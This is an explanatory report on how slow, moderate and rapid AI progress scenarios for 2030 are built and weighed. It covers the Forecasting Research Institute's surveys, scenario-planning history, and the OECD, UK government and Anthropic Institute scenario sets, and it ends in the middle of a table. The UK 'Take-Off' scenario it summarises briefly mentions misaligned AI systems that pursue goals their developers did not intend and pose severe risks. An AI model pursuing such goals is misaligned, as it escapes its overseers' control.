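# Slow, moderate and rapid AI progress scenarios: how they are built and what their spread shows

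## What is an AI progress scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

An AI progress scenario is a written description of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do by a stated date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, uses three scenarios for the end of 2030, describing slow, moderate and rapid progress. In its repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute asks what percentage of the panel will pick each scenario as the best match to reality when 2030 ends. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critical forum post, quotes this question.

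*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in a survey of economists, AI professionals, the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments). In the paper's summary, AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, is an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one.

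These descriptions are scenarios, not forecasts. A forecast is its author's claim about what will happen, expressed as a probability for an event or a value for a quantity such as economic growth. A scenario's author makes no such claim and may think the scenario unlikely. "Robots can help in any factory in the world by 2030" is part of a scenario. "There is a 14% chance that the world of 2030 will look most like the rapid scenario" is a forecast, and readers can later judge the forecaster by it.

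### Combining scenarios into one forecast

A conditional forecast assumes that a given scenario comes true, for example that growth will be 3.5% a year if AI progress is rapid. An unconditional forecast covers every possible scenario, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. Karger and colleagues also call this an "all-things-considered" forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives the three scenarios the probabilities below and expects the growth rates beside them. The numbers are invented for the example.

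| Scenario | Probability | Expected growth if it happens | Probability × growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 2.0% | 0.800 |
| Moderate | 45% | 2.5% | 1.125 |
| Rapid | 15% | 3.5% | 0.525 |
| Unconditional forecast | 100% | | 2.45% |

The unconditional forecast is the sum of the last column. It is close to the moderate figure because the one scenario in which the forecaster expects much faster growth has a low probability. A second forecaster who accepted every growth rate in the table but put the probabilities at 20%, 40% and 40% would have an unconditional forecast of 2.8%. A third might reach 2.8% by keeping the original probabilities and expecting more growth from rapid progress. Anyone who saw only the two 2.8% forecasts would not know that the second forecaster disagrees with the first about the probabilities, while the third disagrees about growth under rapid progress. Karger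 and colleagues therefore asked for the probabilities and the conditional forecasts separately.

Their results follow the same pattern as the example. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate 47.4% and the rapid 14.0%. Their median forecast for annual growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5% unconditionally and 3.3% under rapid progress. At a weight of 14%, the extra 0.8 percentage points raise the overall figure by only about a tenth of a point, so an economist can make an ordinary-looking unconditional forecast and still believe that rapid progress would matter a good deal. This arithmetic is approximate because the weighted sum holds exactly for averages, while these forecasts are medians across respondents, which need not add up in the same way.

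A weaker rule holds for one person's medians as well as averages. The unconditional forecast must lie between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts. For example, someone who expects 2.0%, 2.5% and 3.5% in the three scenarios cannot coherently expect 4% overall. Karger and colleagues checked that each respondent's probabilities summed to one and that the conditional forecasts were consistent with the unconditional one. If answers failed either check, they invited the respondent to revise them. The revisions had little effect on the aggregate forecasts.

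### What planners and forecasters need from a set

A planner does not need this arithmetic. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes how planners usually write a small set of contrasting, plausible futures and test a strategy against them. If the strategy fails badly in one, they change it or prepare a fallback. They can find the weakness without knowing how likely that future is, though its likelihood may affect how much they spend on the fallback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends the same approach to advanced AI. It points out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

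Scenarios written for this purpose tend to be detailed. In "Take-Off", the fifth scenario in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, misaligned systems pose severe risks, the economy grows substantially, many people lose their jobs and competitors neglect safety as they race. A minister can ask what her department would do in that world, but a forecaster would find it harder to estimate the scenario's probability, because each added condition makes the combination less likely. The forecaster would also have to decide whether a future with the capabilities and the growth but not the job losses counts as "Take-Off".

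Forecasters, unlike planners, therefore need scenarios that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Otherwise, the probabilities may not sum to 100%. Suppose that half of the 40% that the forecaster in the table gives to "slow" really belongs to worlds with less progress than the slow scenario describes. If she applied the descriptions literally, she would give 20%, 45% and 15%, and the remaining 20% would not fit any scenario. If instead some futures fit both the slow and the moderate descriptions, honest answers can add up to more than 100%.

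Survey authors can account for futures that match none of their scenarios by adding an option such as "none of these" or by asking for the best match, as Karger and colleagues did. In their instructions, they acknowledged that progress might be slow in some capabilities and faster in others, and told respondents to choose the scenario that fitted best on balance. Every possible future then counts under the scenario closest to it, so "slow" also includes a world in which AI hardly improves at all, even though its description doesn't cover that.

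### Where scenario sets come from

The planner's use is the older one. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, began writing scenarios with associates at RAND in the 1950s. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), Kahn used alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. He later founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and applied the method to broader questions about society.

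In Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. He wanted scenarios to keep analysts from assuming that the future would resemble the present, and to make them work through details they could avoid in abstract discussion. He said that scenarios are not meant for prediction, and he warned against considering only the most probable cases, because history regularly includes events that observers would have found implausible. He also acknowledged that scenarios may be of little or no help with possibilities they leave out.

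Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* contrasts a throw of fair dice with an unexplored continent, which is like a game where the observer may not know how many dice there are or what counts as winning. Kahn also thought that a person's probabilities in the second situation might describe little beyond that person's beliefs. Yet he allowed that polling people of good judgement is sometimes about all an analyst can usefully do. A survey such as LEAP is that kind of poll, and its percentages at least record what panelists believe.

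Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, two planners who had approached Kahn, brought the method to companies. Millett recounts that they changed the meaning of "scenario" from Kahn's path from the present to a description of a future state, however the world might reach it. The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios follow the later meaning, since they describe AI at the end of 2030 but not the developments leading up to it.

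Wack's first attempt at scenarios, at Shell's French subsidiary, combined two uncertainties. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might keep its restrictive oil regime or liberalise it. This gave four futures in a two-by-two grid, a format planners still use. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalled being disappointed with it, because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting strategies that gave managers no basis for a decision. A later set of four scenarios for the whole company covered a wide range of futures, each internally consistent, but still led to no action.

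Wack concluded that scenarios had to change managers' picture of how the world works. In 1972 his team gave Shell's leaders one family of scenarios with a coming disruption in oil supply and another in which supply somehow stayed sufficient. The second family included the "three-miracles" scenario. It required oil companies to make large finds in every major province at once, producing countries to pump out their reserves to suit consumers, and no crisis ever to call for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of the necessary finds at 30% in each province and very low for all of them together. Wack included the scenario because it was so improbable, so that managers who expected business as usual could see what they were relying on.

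Harvard Business Review (2013) says that scenario planning in Shell's style was never really about predicting the future. Wack's own account is less tidy. He called the disruption family the most likely outcome, and by 1973 his team considered the disruption certain, with only its timing and severity in doubt. He did have a forecast, then, and used scenarios to get managers to take it seriously. What he refused to do was attach numerical probabilities to the scenarios. (Wack was writing about his own successes a decade later, so his account is better evidence of what he intended than of how well the method works.)

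Another convention arranges scenarios along one dimension, as low, middle and high. A bank, for example, might write scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid economic growth. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a review of Wack's two articles on scenarios, reports that he distrusted this convention. He thought three such scenarios would tempt managers to treat the middle one as the most likely, and that an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario would tempt them to settle on a point halfway between. He preferred scenarios that described different worlds rather than different outcomes in the same world, ideally two such scenarios plus a third built on what managers already assumed.

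Placing the three scenarios on a single line helps a forecaster because respondents can match almost any level of progress to the nearest scenario. This is much harder when the scenarios are three worlds that differ in kind. So the arrangement that Wack thought bad for managers suits a question about probabilities, provided that respondents do not favor the middle scenario simply because it is in the middle.

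Planners still disagreed about whether scenarios should carry probabilities at all. Millett lists the objections: numbers imply a precision that nobody has, they draw attention away from unlikely but dangerous futures, and teams that can agree on plausible scenarios rarely agree on their odds. Some opponents would have planners treat all scenarios as equally likely, but that also assigns probabilities, such as a third to each of three scenarios. Millett favours probabilities where an organisation has the time and inclination to use them. In his experience, executives come to favour the scenarios they like, and having to state a number exposes the assumptions behind the preference. He had run more than 100 projects, mostly with a method that used probabilities, so he was not neutral, but his point about favourites applies to any set of scenarios that people read without weighing how likely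 each one is.

### Two meanings of spread

A set of scenarios has two kinds of spread, which can differ greatly. Scenario spread is the distance between the AI capabilities that the scenarios describe. Outcome spread is the distance between the forecasts that people make under those scenarios, for growth, employment or anything else. In the table above, the growth forecasts range from 2.0% to 3.5%, an outcome spread of 1.5 percentage points.

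Scenarios with very different AI capabilities can still produce similar economic forecasts. In Karger and colleagues' slow scenario, AI can top up an online grocery cart, while in their rapid one it can compress years of research into months or days. Yet the economists' median growth forecast to 2030 was only 0.8 percentage points higher under the rapid scenario than when they weren't asked to assume any scenario. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so the economists had to judge for themselves how much of it the economy would use. They may expect businesses to adopt the technology slowly, or regulation to hold it back.

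A spread of either kind might reflect uncertainty about the future, disagreement among experts, or the choices of the people who wrote the scenarios. Averaging forecasts hides the difference between uncertainty and disagreement. If all ten members of a panel give slow and rapid progress 50% each, the average is the same as if five were sure of slow progress and five were sure of rapid. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts across LEAP's questions.

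That division takes the questions as given, so it cannot show how their wording affects the results. If the rapid scenario were made less extreme while the beliefs about AI of the forecaster in the table stayed the same, some futures that used to match "moderate" best would now match "rapid". Her probabilities might become 40%, 25% and 35%, and her growth forecasts 2.0%, 2.4% and 3.0%. The outcome spread would then shrink from 1.5 points to 1.0, but her unconditional forecast would still be 2.45%.

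## How were the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios written?

The exact text of the three scenarios matters because a change of wording can change a person's probabilities and growth forecasts even when her beliefs stay the same. Murphy and colleagues give each scenario four paragraphs, more than 800 words in all, and Karger and colleagues reused the descriptions in their economic study. The descriptions cover five domains: research, problem-solving (mainly freelance software work and customer service), creativity, agency (errands and projects) and robotics. The table lists the main thresholds, with separate rows for software and customer service, and robotics split into vehicles, homes and factories.

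| Domain | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student; rarely a new and workable solution to a hard problem | Autonomous labs with human assistants make rapid advances in solar cells or fusion parts, but no revolutions | Autonomous researchers compress years of work into days, weeks or months and produce, for example, bespoke cancer cures |
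| Software work | About half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of 5 days or fewer | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints alongside a human team | Can replace nearly the whole team | No human agent can outperform AI; the same holds for paralegals and clerical staff |
| Creative work | Respectable short stories; a 3-minute song equal to a major-label release | A 100,000-word novel that needs only normal editing; a 5-minute song equal to the best releases | A novel of Pulitzer or Booker calibre; an album equal to a Grammy Album of the Year |
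| Household and office assistance | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour; books a week's family holiday | Rearranges the holiday when plans change; runs multiday projects for executives | Negotiates book and film contracts; manages a publisher and a film studio as well as highly competent chief executives |
| Vehicles | No level-5 self-driving car | Level-5 robotaxis exist | Level-5 robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |
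| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do both in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Do both in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing, faster and more reliably than most people |
| Factory robots | Specific, repetitive precision tasks | Switch between tasks without extensive reprogramming | The full range of tasks, including those that need the most dexterity |

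Level 5 is the highest grade of driving automation. A level-5 car can drive on any road in its region, in any conditions a typically skilled driver could manage.

The steps between scenarios are hard to compare across domains. In software, the jobs grow from a day to a working week between slow and moderate, and the share that AI can handle rises from half to almost all. The rapid scenario compares AI with human freelancers instead of using job length. For vehicles, a single achievement separates slow from moderate, and the rapid scenario adds a safety figure. If "99.9% safer" means 99.9% fewer accidents per mile, robotaxis would have one accident for every thousand that human drivers have over the same distance. In music, AI already matches an ordinary major-label song in the slow scenario, so it needs only to become excellent to reach the moderate one. The spread of these scenarios therefore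 has no common unit, and "moderate" need not be halfway between slow and rapid in any domain.

The slow scenario includes limits as well as achievements. AI rarely solves hard problems in new ways, no car reaches level 5, and household robots still need help. The moderate scenario also has limits, since its inventions are only improvements and people still run the boardrooms. Few real futures will fit any of the three scenarios exactly. To match the slow or moderate description literally, AI would have to pass every threshold and stay within every limit. If level-5 cars arrived but little else improved, the world would exceed the slow scenario's limit on cars while falling short of the moderate scenario in most other respects.

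### The rules for counting a capability

Respondents are to judge capability alone, so a system counts even if regulation, social norms or slow integration keep it out of use. In June 2026, for example, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). An order like that does not affect which scenario the world matches. A capability counts if "there exists an AI system" that has it, cheaply and reliably enough, so an unreleased laboratory model could be enough.

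The descriptions sometimes mix capability with adoption, though. Whether writers "enjoy a small productivity boost" or people still run boardrooms depends partly on what people choose to do with AI. A respondent who follows the rule has to read such sentences as claims about what AI could do if people let it.

The next test is that the computing must cost no more than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". That phrase is ambiguous. Suppose an AI system takes ten minutes and $50 of computing to finish a job that would take a professional eight hours at $60 an hour. If "the same amount of time" means the AI's ten minutes, the limit is $10 and the system fails. If it means the professional's eight hours, the limit is $480 and the system passes. The second reading is surely the intended one, since the first would penalise AI for being fast,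 and Karger and colleagues summarise the rule as doing the work as inexpensively as humans do today.

On a literal reading, only computing costs count towards the limit. A household robot with $200,000 of motors and sensors would pass if its computing were cheap, even though hardly any household could afford it. The limit is fairly strict for software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A commercial system can qualify at up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A system that cost three times as much as a person could therefore be AGI by that definition but not count towards the rapid scenario.

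The software thresholds are harder to reach than they may look, because AI must typically do a task at least as reliably as the people who do it for a living. One system might do half of all eight-hour jobs as dependably as a professional and be unable to do the rest, while another attempts them all and succeeds at a random half. Both would score 50% on a test that counted finished jobs, but only the first meets the slow scenario's software threshold, and a client of the second would have to check all its work.

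This complicates any comparison with benchmarks. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. A competent professional presumably fails less than one time in five at routine work, so the length at professional reliability would be shorter. (The rule can't apply in full to the slow scenario's household robots, which need occasional guidance by definition. The authors allow for this by saying that reliability depends on context.)

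The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, but not when it reaches that level. AI that reached the rapid thresholds in 2027 and then stalled would count the same as AI that reached them in December 2030, even though businesses would have had three more years to use it. The economic study's growth question covers the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, so it ends almost a year before the scenarios' date. Someone who expects rapid capabilities to arrive late in 2030 should therefore expect the last advances to have almost no effect on that growth figure. This timing may explain part of the modest difference that economists reported between their forecast under rapid progress and their unconditional forecast.

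### Fast software, slow robots

The instruction to choose the scenario that fits best on balance came without weights for the five domains.

Suppose a respondent is certain what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. She expects that no human freelance engineer will outperform it and that it will write prize-worthy novels and manage a publishing company, so her forecasts for problem-solving, creativity and agency match the rapid scenario. Her forecast for research matches the moderate one. She also expects that robots will still need help with the dishwasher and that no car will have reached level 5 autonomy, so her forecast for robotics matches the slow one. She could score slow as 1, moderate as 2 and rapid as 3, but her choice of scenario would still depend on how she combined the scores across domains.

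| Method | Result | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most common level | Three domains of five are rapid | Rapid |
| Average the domains equally | (2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 5 = 2.4 | Moderate |
| Give problem-solving and agency 30% each, research 20%, creativity and robotics 10% each | 2.6 | Rapid |
| Take the weakest domain | Robotics is slow | Slow |

(The scores treat the two steps between scenarios as equally large, for which the text gives no warrant.)

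Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, ruled out the last method. Writing in a personal capacity in the discussion under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, he explained that "best matching" doesn't require AI to achieve every capability and that the authors were not looking at the minimum across domains. The respondent still has to choose between moderate and rapid. The economic study asked respondents to divide 100 points among the five domains by their importance to AI's economic impact, but did not tell them to use those weights when choosing a scenario.

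Her own weights don't settle her answer, because the question is about what a panel of experts will choose in 2030. That panel is meant to resemble LEAP's current one, in which 40% of members work in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. She might guess that most panelists will care more about software than about dishwashers, and so lean towards rapid. She can't be sure, so it makes sense for her to divide her percentages between moderate and rapid, with perhaps a little for slow. Her answer would then look like uncertainty about AI, although she is only unsure how the panelists will weigh the domains.

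Uneven progress causes a different problem when the scenarios become conditions for other forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects a world that the panel would call "rapid", and in the economic study she has to forecast GDP growth "assuming the rapid AI progress scenario". She could take the description literally and imagine capable robots in every home and factory, or she could imagine the world she actually expects, which matches "rapid" best but has clumsy robots. Growth could easily be higher in the first. If she gives a probability for all the worlds that match "rapid" best but a growth rate for the literal description alone, the weighted sum of her conditional forecasts will not equal her unconditional forecast, even though her arithmetic is correct.

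The scenarios describe software and robotics as advancing together, which becomes a bigger problem as the Forecasting Research Institute puts them to new uses. In May and June 2026 the institute asked for forecasts of cybercrime losses, global catastrophes and democratic backsliding under specified AI progress scenarios, including comparisons of slow and rapid progress. The scenarios include details such as robots that can fix plumbing, which have little bearing on online fraud. A forecaster who expects software to advance faster than robotics must either assume the same pace for both or decide privately which parts of the description to ignore.

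### Why only three options?

Murphy's defence was that a question cannot be both short and complete, and that adding scenarios to cover more possibilities soon produces too many. Five domains with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the survey describes the three in which every domain advances together. Nobody could answer a survey that described all 243. Murphy also argued that a heavier burden would lower the quality of the answers. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert already spent 44 minutes on each of the first three LEAP surveys.

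In a study of conditional forecasts, each added scenario increases the work. The economic study's growth question alone required 16 numbers: three percentiles without a condition, one median each for slow and moderate progress, and three percentiles for rapid progress, all at two dates. A fourth scenario would have added at least two more numbers to this question and more to every other outcome.

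With a separate question for each domain, respondents would have given 15 percentages instead of three, and one who expected fast software and slow robots could have said so directly. But the answers would not have shown whether respondents expected the domains to advance together. Someone who gives rapid software and rapid robotics a 30% chance each might believe that they will always occur together or that they never will. Forecasts conditional on the overall state of the world would still have needed descriptions that combine the domains.

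Murphy did not claim that the three scenarios covered every possible outcome. He said this question was unusually focused on brevity and that other LEAP questions allow a wider range of outcomes. One uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which respondents rate AI's impact from level 5 (comparable to a leading brand of windscreen wipers) to level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). He also acknowledged that some colleagues found the scenario questions much less compelling than the rest of the survey.

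His argument is stronger against a long list of scenarios than against one more option. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute and defended the question in the same discussion, agreed that the question might have included an option for progress that falls short of all three scenarios. Such an option would have taken respondents little time and partly addressed the objection that the slow scenario is too advanced.

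The designers had also tested versions with a section on current capabilities. Such a section might have helped, because people disagreed about the present as much as about the future. Some respondents thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario, while the post's author thought that scenario described something close to AGI. Two people with those views could expect identical AI in 2030 and still choose different scenarios. Murphy agreed that beliefs about current AI affect the answers, but said that such additions also make the survey more burdensome. Toby Crisford, another commenter, proposed asking about current capabilities in a separate question, so that disagreement about the present would not obscure the forecasts.

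The economic study asked respondents five multiple-choice questions about current technology, such as how long a software task AI could complete in more than half of attempts. The answers show which respondents are well informed, but the questions don't give everyone the same starting point the way a description of current AI would have.

### What changed between the two surveys

The three descriptions are the same in LEAP's first wave and in the economic study, but the text around them changed in several places. Murphy and colleagues compared AI's reliability with that of people who do the same tasks professionally "in 2025", and the later survey omits those two words. Taken literally, this could set a higher standard, because a professional in 2030 may make fewer mistakes with AI's help than one working in 2025. The omission was probably not deliberate, since Karger and colleagues still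 refer to the reliability of "humans today" when they summarise the rule. They also added a sentence saying that the scenarios refer to capability at the end of 2030, which makes little difference because each description already begins with that date.

Changes to the question could matter more. LEAP panelists considered which scenario would best match "the general level of AI progress", and in December 2030 the institute plans to ask a panel about "AI capabilities progress". In the economic study, respondents imagined a panel choosing the scenario that "best matches the world as it is then", which also covers adoption. The study still told respondents to consider only capabilities, but those who pictured offices and factories in 2030 might have found that instruction harder to follow.

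The later survey's panel is also hypothetical, and its designers listed the kinds of expert on it but not their shares. An economist could imagine a panel with many more economists than LEAP's 10%, and so expect it to weigh the five domains differently. The designers also replaced the share of panelists choosing each scenario with the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice. They told respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts.

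Before respondents gave their own probabilities, the economic study showed them the average answers that LEAP's experts had given in June 2025, which put the moderate scenario well ahead at 47.9%. Agreement between the two surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that answered independently.

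## What other methods are used to build AI scenarios?

Three other scenario sets from 2026 explain some of the path to 2030, which the slow, moderate and rapid descriptions do not. The OECD started from current trends and considered how they might change, the UK government combined several uncertainties, and an Anthropic institute ran its assumptions through an economic model.

### Departing from current trends

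In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, to give governments a baseline for planning. The scenarios are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. According to a summary published with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI.

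Hobbs and colleagues began with the trends behind recent progress. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Either trend could weaken. Further increases in model size may bring smaller gains, and training models to reason may help mainly in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. The paper cites estimates that developers could still train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but that electricity shortages would begin to limit growth at about that time.

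Each scenario pairs a description of AI in 2030 with a pathway, which is an account of what happened to those trends.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | About as capable as in 2025; handles short, clearly scoped tasks with a lot of human help | Current methods hit fundamental limits, and no innovation as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) replaces them |
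| Progress Slows | Handles well-scoped computer tasks that take people hours or days | Current methods mature, the easy improvements run out, and weaker returns discourage investment |
| Progress Continues | Handles many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Larger training runs or new algorithms keep delivering gains like those of the past decade |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, though robots mostly lag behind | Larger training runs combine with algorithmic breakthroughs and growing help from AI in building AI |

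The pathways revive Kahn's older idea of a scenario as a sequence of events. For the two lower scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues also give historical parallels. Passenger aircraft speeds rose greatly between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the drugs that were easier to find. These cases show that rapid progress can end, but they provide little evidence about whether AI is near such a point.

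A scenario can come about in ways other than its pathway. Progress could also stall because investors withdraw, the public objects or governments intervene, and a technical stall could happen while investment stays high. Both a collapse in AI investment and a technical limit that left the industry otherwise healthy would fit "Progress Stalls", but a finance ministry would presumably respond to them differently.

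#### How experts and evidence entered

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed AI experts and asked experts and national delegations to comment on their analysis. The contributors included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as the writing team of the International AI Safety Report. Ideas therefore passed both ways between that report and the analysis by Hobbs and colleagues, so where the two agree, neither independently confirms the other.

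The experts reported low confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress and agreed that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios, so Hobbs and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. They do give arguments for and against the lower scenarios. For example, they note that progress could stall if new algorithms fail to appear, as in past "winters" of AI research, but argue that some useful innovation is likely over five years and that even disappointing returns to scale would bring some improvement.

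To make the scenarios comparable, the paper scores them from 1 to 5 on nine OECD indicators, including language, problem solving and physical manipulation, with 5 being roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator. In Progress Stalls, those scores stay the same. In Progress Slows, language rises to 4, and social interaction, problem solving and metacognition (a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning) rise from 2 to 3, while both robotics indicators stay at 2. Hobbs and colleagues call the scenario scores hypothetical, and the scores are not additional evidence for the scenarios.

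The scenarios use measured trends more directly when they project the length of tasks that AI can complete at least half the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once from its 2025 level and then stops growing, so for software tasks it goes from 2 hours to 4. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer, and the length for software tasks reaches 2 days by mid-2030.

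The second figure can be roughly reconstructed by assuming that each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. The paper puts the recent doubling time for software at seven months, so successive doublings would take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months. Those four doublings would raise the length from 2 hours to 32 in about 43 months. Counting from October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends, about 13 months would then remain before mid-2030, enough for roughly two thirds of another doubling. The result is about 50 hours, or two days of 24 hours. If every doubling took seven months, it would be about 500 hours.

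Scenarios built this way depend heavily on their starting point. The UK government cites METR's estimate that, in February 2026, leading models could complete 12-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate. The OECD paper came out that month, so its four-hour plateau was already too low for software.

#### Variations for uneven progress

The four main scenarios assume that different abilities keep advancing at roughly their current relative rates, with robotics behind language. Because this assumption may be wrong, Hobbs and colleagues add two variations to each scenario. In "Simple Robots", a variation on Progress Slows, robots learn to carry out multi-step tasks in cluttered spaces and changing light, and both robotics scores rise from 2 to 3 while the other seven scores stay the same. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variation on Progress Stalls, systems get better at problems such as mathematics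 but still lose track on longer tasks.

With the variations, the set has 12 descriptions and covers some of the uneven progress that the three-scenario survey left out for brevity. Planners can pick the ones relevant to their work.

### Combining uncertainties

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* begins with a list of important questions that nobody can yet answer. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) uses the simplest version of this approach, combining two uncertainties, how far AI advances and how ready the workforce is, to produce four futures. This is the two-by-two grid that Wack tried at Shell's French subsidiary. More uncertainties produce more combinations, and the authors have to decide which to keep.

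The UK procedure dates from 2023, when officials developed the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. More than 70 experts contributed through workshops. The UK government describes four steps:

1. Officials identified factors that were both highly important and highly uncertain. They settled on five: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.
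2. For each factor they defined two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030.
3. Two outcomes for each of five factors gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Officials compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.
4. Officials wrote a full narrative for each of the five.

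Officials dropped 19 combinations because their parts were inconsistent, and the vote eliminated eight consistent ones. The first cut can depend on very few judgments. For example, if analysts decide that widespread, autonomous use of AI cannot occur alongside frequent, severe malfunctions, they remove 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can still take either value. Three such decisions can remove up to 24. If one of them is mistaken, the scenarios leave out a whole class of possible futures.

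In the vote, a combination could lose because it resembled another too closely, even if it was coherent and likely. The five winning combinations were therefore deliberately varied, and the differences between them do not measure how much the experts' expectations differed.

#### The 2026 set

For the new edition, officials kept most of the framework but separated labour displacement from adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. That made six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each scenario has a position from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, which in principle allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

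Officials also rewrote all the narratives and added "Augmented Growth", a scenario with new themes, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, so the balance of the set was partly an editorial decision.

| Capability by 2030 | Scenario | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited adoption; job losses confined to certain roles; security measures contain most harms |
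| The same | Open Frontier | Wider adoption; considerable job losses; security measures struggle |
| AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks; many new jobs and an economic boom |
| The same | Transformation Economy | AI takes over most tasks from people; widespread job losses, with profits mostly going abroad |
| AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Large economic gains, widespread job losses and severe risks from misaligned systems (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) |

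Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability and describe AI with almost the same abilities, but their outcomes differ considerably. In Slow Burn, progress slows because developers run short of computing power and good data and reach the limits of current designs. In Open Frontier, it slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply chains for computing. Open Frontier also scores 5 for distribution, against 3 for Slow Burn, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with closed ones. In that scenario, businesses adopt AI more widely and attackers gain an advantage over defenders.

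None of the final five scenarios pairs very capable AI with low adoption. Officials generally assumed that better systems would be more widely used, though they acknowledge that legal barriers, organisational habits or restricted access could prevent it. The set also has no take-off in which AI remains under control, because its only scenario at the highest capability level includes misaligned systems and an arms race. Officials left out any intervention by the UK government so that departments could test policies against the scenarios, which partly explains this gap. They say that more positive futures are possible with the right intervention. Someone who read only these five could still conclude that AI this capable always brings a loss of control, when that link comes from how officials chose the scenarios.

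The ends of each scale are also choices. A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in 2026, so a plateau like the OECD's falls outside the scale. The UK government did not estimate how likely the scenarios are, and says the real future will include elements of each.

### Running a numerical model

The UK narratives describe growth as "minimal" or "substantial" without giving a figure. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a model of the US economy that turns assumptions about AI into numerical paths for GDP, wages and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. The authors say the views are their own, not Anthropic's, but several inputs come from data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An online tool lets anyone change the assumptions and see the results.

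The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, that people or capital can perform. It assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4% of workers, and that GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI. A scenario is a set of values that Korinek and colleagues chose for the inputs below at the start of 2030.

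| Input | Meaning | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
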